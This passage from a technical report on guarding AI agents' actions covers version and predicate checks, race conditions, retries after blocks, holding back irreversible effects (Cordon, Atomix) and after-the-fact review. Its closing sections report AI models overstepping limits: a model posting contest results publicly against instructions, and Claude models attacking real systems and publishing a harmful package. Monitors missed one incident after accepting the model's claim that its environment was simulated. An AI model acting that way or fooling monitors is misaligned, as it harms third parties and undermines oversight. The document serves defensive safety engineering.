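| Doesn't check whether the action has already happened | 10% |
| Doesn't check that the data are intact | 0% |
| Lacks both of the last two checks | 15% |
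| Checks the right conditions on the wrong record | 36.2% |

The second and third rows are equal because one of the five harmful cases was a withdrawn permission, and both faults let every such case through. An outdated cache therefore gave no protection against withdrawn permissions, the change it was supposed to detect. Caches of this kind are common. According to AWS's *authorizerResultTtlInSeconds*, API Gateway, which passes requests on to other services, keeps authorization results for 300 seconds by default. Customers can extend this to up to an hour, or set it to zero to switch the cache off.

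Removing the integrity check alone did no harm, because in these operations the check for repeated actions caught the same cases. Removing only the repetition check let 10% through, and removing both let 15% through. A designer who tested the checks one at a time would have concluded that the integrity check was unnecessary.

Conditions can also block too much. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that turns a company's written policies into checks on an agent's tools. One shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The first version of the check blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two that look up the customer, so the agent could never have used any of them. The same kind of mistake appeared in 4 of 53 draft conditions for the shop, and *NOMOS* includes a repair step that exempts the tools needed to meet a condition.

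Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when nobody has thought of a condition by adding five dangers that the predicates did not cover. They ran each one 20 times and always got the same result.

| Change while the agent was deciding | Global check | Version check | Predicate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approval for a new access right expires | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Somebody promotes a newer snapshot | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
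| Another replacement of the same password or key begins | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Another job starts to rely on a file that the agent is about to delete | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The shared pool runs out of capacity for a job that the agent is about to enlarge | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The version check did better on the first three changes because each one altered the record. The last two were made in other tables, so they affected neither the record's version nor the counter used by the global check, which did not cover every table despite its name.

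So the choice between a version check and a predicate check depends partly on what a mistake costs. Let n be the number of harmless changes to a record and h the number of harmful ones that the predicate doesn't cover. If a needless block costs c and an unsafe write costs C, the version check is cheaper when

h × C > n × c.

If an unsafe deletion does a thousand times as much harm as a needless block, the version check is the better choice once the predicate check misses more than one dangerous change for every thousand harmless ones. Designers can only guess h, because it counts the dangers they haven't thought of. The version check seems the safer default for rare and destructive operations, while the predicate check is probably better for frequent ones with well-understood conditions, such as restarting a failed job.

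### A reference that arrives during a deletion

The deletion case resembles the rule about the two backups, since the safety of deleting one thing depends on a record somewhere else. Here the agent may delete a stored file only if no job refers to it, and the references are in a separate table. Zheng and colleagues first added the missing condition to the command itself: delete the file if no reference to it exists. This works if somebody has already committed a reference, but it fails if the two operations overlap:

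1. Another program locks the file's record and adds a reference, which it hasn't committed yet.
2. The agent's deletion starts. The database doesn't show it the uncommitted reference, and the command waits for the lock.
3. The other program commits the reference and releases the lock.
4. The deletion resumes and marks the file as deleted, although a job now refers to it.

PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains why. At the default level, read committed, a command that has waited for a row rechecks its conditions against the new version of that row, but it still doesn't see the other program's changes to other rows. The command therefore uses current data for the file and old data for the references.

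The repair splits the deletion into two commands within one transaction. The first command only locks the file's record. The second, which begins once the transaction holds the lock, checks for references and deletes the file if there are none. At read committed, each new command gets a fresh snapshot, so the second one finds the reference. The table shows the results of 100 trials of each combination.

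| Deletion | No reference | Reference committed earlier | Reference added during the deletion | Median time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the file's record | Deleted | Deleted unsafely | Deleted unsafely | 2.10 |
| Also checks references, in one command | Deleted | Refused | Deleted unsafely | 2.11 |
| Locks the record first, then checks | Deleted | Refused | Refused | 2.31 |

The lock protects the file only if every program that adds a reference takes the same lock first. In the backup example, the nightly job would have had to lock the same record as the agent.

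The repair also depends on the isolation level. At repeatable read, which is stronger than read committed, all the commands in a transaction share the snapshot from its first command. Here the first command waits for the lock, so its snapshot would be too old to contain the new reference. PostgreSQL reports an error at that level if the other program has changed the locked row, but not if it has only locked it. By these rules, running the repair at repeatable read would bring the fault back. Zheng and colleagues tested the repair only at read committed.

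A lock in one database can't stop a fact in another system from changing. In another setup, the monitor asked a separate authorization service for permission and then made a conditional write without the policy clause. Unsafe writes occurred in 9.1% of all trials, namely all 320 in which somebody withdrew the permission between the two steps. With randomly timed changes, the rate never exceeded 0.5%. Zheng and colleagues suggest a token that the database checks as it makes the write, much like the reservations in commit-time authorization.

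### What agents do after a block

A block protects the record, but the agent still has to decide what to do next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different notices after 1,839 blocks where retrying would have been unsafe. The table shows how often the models retried after the least and most informative notices, both on average and for the models that retried most and least often.

| What the notice contained | All four models | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
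|---|---|---|---|
| The version has changed, plus a reading from a copy that may lag behind | 48.2% | 96.5% | 26.9% |
| The version has changed, plus the current record | 26.6% | 86.7% | 1.2% |
| A condition has failed, plus the current record | 5.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Which condition has failed, and its current value | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0% |

A lagging copy may still show the old facts, so nothing appears to block the action. Models retried most often when an earlier attempt had already succeeded but its result wasn't visible yet, doing so in 81.9% of these cases. Most of the reduction in retries came from supplying current facts and describing the problem as a failed condition. Naming which condition failed reduced retries by another 3.6 points, less than the five points set in advance as the smallest reduction that would matter.

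The predicate check would also block these retries, so they would only waste time. A version check offers less protection, because once the agent has reread the current record, the runtime holds the new version number and a second attempt passes. The check then ensures only that the agent received the new facts. The model must still act on them properly, which Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to do.

Other studies have also found that refusals work better with an explanation. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a monitor whose rules come with computer-checked proofs, explaining each refusal reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. Agents also met the missing requirement and completed the call in 9.1% of refused actions, up from 5.5%. The share of tasks they finished rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. *MetaPermit* (2026) compared kinds of refusal in 70 cases with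 one model. After a plain "tool call denied", the agent ran into further refusals 70% of the time, only slightly less than the 77% with no message. Explaining which condition had failed helped it finish the user's task more often.

Part of the trouble may be how the agent's software records the failure. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The software added each failed call and its error message to the transcript, as most agent software does. When the models chose among four possible next calls, their probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it, mostly because they tended to copy the call's text from the transcript. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help, and deleting the attempt restored the situation that had led to it. Replacing the exact call with a description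 of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. These were ordinary errors, not safety blocks, and much larger models may behave differently, but this replacement is easy to try.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a fuller reply for agents that edit the same files. When a version check rejects an edit, the agent receives the file's current contents, a list of what changed since it last read the file, and the other files it relied on that are now out of date. It also gets a short reservation on the file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

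A retry may need a new approval too. In one case from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the first attempt failed because its data was badly formatted, and the agent quietly tried again. The monitor treated the confirmation as used up and blocked the second attempt. The block looks needless if the booking was the same. But an agent that corrects its data before retrying may also change what it books, and the customer has agreed only to the first version.

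### Rechecking only what a change affects

Many services accept a version number with a write but can't evaluate a condition. Kubernetes' *Preconditions*, for example, lists only two requirements a request can set, the object's version and its unique identifier. An agent that uses such a service would seem stuck with needless blocks.

In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this. When a version changes, their system, ATR, rechecks the decision before deciding whether to drop it. In their example, an agent that may refund up to £100 proposes an £80 refund for a defective item and waits for approval. A version check would stop the refund after any of the changes below.

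| Change during the wait | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Updates the name and keeps the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keeps the refund |
| Somebody corrects the record: the item wasn't defective | Has the agent plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker pays the refund | Blocks the refund |

ATR stores the facts the agent read, the conditions under which the decision holds, and the links between them. Each condition is a short piece of code that checks, for example, whether the current limit is at least 80. The agent's written reasoning doesn't count as a condition. When a fact changes, ATR follows the links to the pending actions and reruns only the conditions the change could affect.

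Before the action takes effect, ATR reads the current versions again. Let P be the set of conditions for the action and B the set of facts whose versions the target system can compare. The action goes through only if

p is true for every condition p in P, and

version now(x) = version checked(x) for every fact x in B.

The target system makes the comparison in the second line and the write in a single step. The comparison uses the version ATR has just tested, not the one the agent read before the wait. If the record changes between ATR's test and the write, the target rejects the write and ATR tests the conditions again. The agent has to plan again only if a condition fails.

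In 210,000 runs, a plain version check made the agent replan after all 84,000 harmless changes. ATR caused no replanning after these changes and released no invalid action. But the runs repeated just 15 cases 14,000 times each, without a language model. The developers also used their own rules both as ATR's conditions and as the standard for judging it, so, as with ShiftGuard's predicate check, the perfect score shows that the program follows its rules.

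Following the links saves time when an agent has read a lot. With 4,093 recorded facts, ATR took 9.3 microseconds, while a version that searched all of them took about 2.6 milliseconds. Even the slower time is short compared with a model call. The saving would matter more if each recheck required a request to a distant service, but the researchers didn't measure that case.

ATR can also miss changes to facts in other systems. In one test, somebody lowered the refund limit after ATR had checked it. The target accepted all 100 refunds when it compared only the order's version, but rejected all 100 when it also compared the refund policy's version. If the target can't compare a fact that matters for authority or for an irreversible action, ATR blocks the action by default.

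CoAgent (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues) leaves this judgement to the agent, which can weigh a change that no programmer foresaw. ATR's conditions produce the same result every time, but they exist only where somebody has written them.

The links can also be incomplete. When Lyu, Ren and colleagues randomly removed the one link that mattered from 10% of unsafe runs, ATR let 9.97% of the unsafe runs through. Designers who aren't sure which facts a decision used can link it to everything the agent read. ATR then rechecks more than it needs to, but it won't miss a change because of a missing link.

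## Tool calls that cannot be undone: holding effects back until they are checked

A database can reject a write or discard it at any time before the commit. But if an agent sends an email in the middle of a task and a later step fails, rolling back the database leaves the email in the recipient's inbox. Payments and hotel bookings have the same problem because the bank and the hotel commit changes to their own records.

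Separate databases can share a commit point if they all support a protocol such as two-phase commit. Each database first guarantees that it can make its change, and then a coordinator signals all of them to go ahead or all of them to drop it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that mail servers and most web services offer no such protocol. An agent that books a flight and emails the traveller therefore passes two commit points, and a failure can occur between them.

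### A payment retried after a timeout

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for £80.

1. The agent's software sends the payment request.
2. The payment service moves £80 and records the payment.
3. The connection fails before the reply arrives.
4. After 30 seconds the software stops waiting and reports a timeout.

The agent knows only that no reply came. The payment may have gone through, the service may still be processing it, or the request may never have arrived. If the agent tries again and the first request also goes through, the supplier gets £160. If it doesn't try again and the request never arrived, the supplier gets nothing. Looking up the payment before retrying doesn't rule out paying twice, because a delayed request won't be in the records yet and may still go through after the lookup.

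An idempotency key solves this. The key is an identifier, such as "invoice 1042", that the software attaches to the request. The service stores the key and the result in the same transaction as the payment. When a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and moves no money, so the supplier gets £80 whichever request arrives first.

Every attempt at the same payment has to use the same key. Software that creates a new key for each retry gets no protection, and neither does an agent that loses its record of the first attempt and starts again with a new one. The service must also keep each key for as long as anyone might retry. The key only prevents a repeat payment, so if the supplier had cancelled the invoice beforehand, the service would still pay it once. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) lists duplicated outside actions among the things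 that can go wrong when an agent's task fails partway.

### Undoing steps with further steps

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed "sagas" for work that would take too long as one database transaction. A saga splits the work into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits separately, and gives each step a compensating step C that reverses its result. If a step fails after the first k have finished, the program runs their compensations in reverse order:

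T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. If the car booking fails, a saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still owe the hotel a cancellation fee, and another guest may have gone elsewhere because the hotel looked full. If the email has already gone out, the agent can send a correction but can't take back the first message.

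No later action can really undo publication either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest in training small language models. The model was told to post results only to Slack, but it also submitted them to the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

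### One decision for the whole task

The alternative is to hold such effects back until a check is complete. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for a whole task at a time. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note to a file and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. A monitor that judged each call separately would find nothing unusual in reading logs or in messaging the team.

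Cordon handles the task in three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a separate copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, but they don't affect the real files. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. Each entry records the recipient, the content, an idempotency key and the earlier results from which the content came.
2. **Validate.** Cordon examines the file changes, the outbox and the links between results together. It can trace the message back through the summary to the log with the secret key, even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact text.
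3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the copy and cancels the messages.

Let W and D be the task's local writes and deletions, and E its outside effects. Let Cₜ be the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy as they stand at time t. Task T may commit at time t only if

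valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

So the outside effects must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to reverse the local changes.

Releasing a message creates the same uncertainty as in the payment example, because Cordon could crash after sending the message but before recording that it was sent. When Cordon restarts, it resends a message that may have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the task for audit or compensation.

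Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect if nothing intervened. The workflows combined nine kinds of existing defence, such as sandboxes and output filters, with five kinds of risk. Chen and colleagues wrote their own imitation of each defence.

| | Stopped before the effect | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
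| Imitations of existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a clean-up command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to change, so a sandbox could let it run. Cordon ran it on the copy, found that it deleted more files than the policy permitted, and discarded the deletions.

The comparison somewhat favors Cordon because each workflow tested one defence against one risk, whereas a company would normally use several defences together. The team also chose risks that only become visible across several steps, which Cordon was designed to catch. Cordon did not lower the agent's scores on ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90.0% on part of τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and 100% on part of Terminal-Bench in both cases.

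In 15 trials with failed runs, Cordon typically undid local file changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume every time. It could never resume after Git's restore command, which typically left 73 differences behind.

### Waiting for earlier work to finish

Mohammadi and colleagues designed Atomix for several agents that work at once. One agent can finish its task while another agent's earlier work on the same record is still under way. Atomix therefore separates what a task may touch from when its effects become final.

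A small adapter around each tool lists what each call reads and what it may change. Once every call has returned, the software that runs the agent "seals" the task so it can't add anything to the list. Atomix then waits until no earlier task can still affect anything on the list.

Each task T has a number e(T) that gives its place in the order. For each record r, frontier(r) rises to e only after every task that touches r and has a number lower than e has finished. Atomix settles T only when

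frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r on T's list.

Suppose task 7 is cancelling an order while task 8 changes its delivery address and prepares an email to the customer. Atomix holds the email until task 7 finishes. If the cancellation goes through, task 8 has relied on an outdated version of the order, so Atomix aborts task 8 and discards the email.

Cordon puts every outside action in the outbox, but Atomix treats effects differently depending on whether it can reverse them.

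| Kind of effect | When it happens | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|
| A hotel booking | Immediately | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| A local file that Atomix can buffer | When the task settles | Atomix discards it |
| An email | When the task settles | Atomix never sends it |

Booking the hotel immediately gives the agent a real confirmation that it can use in later steps. But the booking affects the hotel and its other guests, even though Atomix may later cancel it.

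To test whether emails were held back, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of five reasons for abandoning a task, such as a failed tool or an outdated reading. None of the 500 emails should have gone out.

| Protection | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

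All the methods delivered another 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods that also hold effects back matched Atomix's result of zero, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of special code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The last row shows how much depends on the person who writes the adapter. In another test, adapters that listed too few records led to 66 violations in 200 trials.

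Mohammadi and colleagues also tested a GPT-4.1 agent in a simulated shop where they made 30% of tool calls fail. The agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly with Atomix and 16 (53%) with replay, but at most 7% with any of the other six methods. Atomix helped most when a call failed after its effect but before its reply, as in the payment example. In a test that combined faults, competing agents and confirmations that couldn't be recalled, 84% of runs were clean with Atomix and 82% with optimistic control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

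No system that sits above the tools, including Atomix, can guarantee that either both of two held effects happen or neither does. If a task sends an email and then transfers money, the transfer may fail after the email has been sent. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effect went out.

### What holding costs

Cordon's workflows took an average of 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every risky task. They took 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected the risky tasks, because the agent stopped sooner. Every workflow in the test set was risky, so these times are weak evidence of the delay on ordinary work.

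Holding back a tool call also withholds its result from the agent. The agent gets a message from Atomix that its email is in the queue, which is enough for most emails. But an agent that needs a booking number for its next step can't continue while the booking is on hold.

The greater danger is that a held effect becomes outdated before it is released. Suppose an agent prepares an email at 10:00 telling a customer that a refund is on its way, and the monitor confirms that the refund is in order. The email waits for a manager to approve it. At 11:00 somebody cancels the refund, and at 11:30 the manager releases the email, so the customer is promised a refund that has already been cancelled.

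If a relevant fact changes at random, on average once a day, the chance that it changes during a wait of h hours is

1 − e^(−h/24).

The chance that the refund changes while the email is held is about 4% for a one-hour hold and 28% for an eight-hour hold. A held effect therefore needs a second check at release. If that check comes one second before the email leaves, the chance of a change in between falls to roughly 0.001%. It can't reach zero because the mail server, unlike a database with a predicate check, doesn't test whether the refund still stands.

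Cordon checks the task against the intent, authority and policy in force when it commits, so it would catch a withdrawn permission. Its rule doesn't mention outside facts such as the refund's status, so a designer would probably have to write those into the policy. Atomix aborts a waiting task if an earlier task changes something the waiting task has read, but only if the change goes through Atomix, so it would miss a refund cancellation made in another program.

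### Review after the agent has acted

Many monitors read the record of what an agent did minutes or months later, without holding back any effects. Developers described several such systems in 2026, after their own models had caused incidents.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were instructed that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left access open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

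The search for further cases shows that such review can cover many transcripts but can find incidents months late. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search had missed a group of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

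A check before an action could not have provided this overview, and no action could have waited for the later analysis that let Anthropic correct its own explanation. In July the company had said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Researchers later reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

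In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Taking the package down prevented further downloads but did not undo the effects on those 15 systems.

A reviewer can also adopt the agent's mistaken view of the world. When Anthropic tested new after-the-fact monitors on the three main incidents, the monitors missed the one with the package. They accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated, and so found no real harm. The transcript was complete, but the monitors also needed information about what the model was actually connected to.

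Some reviews happen while the agent is still working. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks reads the whole session so far and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. It can therefore detect a harmful sequence of steps that each look acceptable, as Cordon can, but by then the earlier steps have taken effect. If the agent acts every 10 seconds and a review takes 5 minutes, the agent completes another 30 actions before the pause.

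OpenAI replayed earlier sessions with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged all the missed actions low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

OpenAI describes monitoring as a way to limit harm. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity to automated investigations, followed by a human response. The stated aim is to let people intervene before an incident escalates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model's own alignment the main means of preventing misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection.

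Anthropic responded to its incidents by adding a classifier that runs before the tool call. If the model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

A slower review can also prevent harm if the effect is still on hold when the review ends. If a company held outgoing emails in an outbox for ten minutes, a monitor that needed five minutes to read the session could cancel a harmful email before it was sent. The company would have to recheck the facts in the remaining emails before releasing them.
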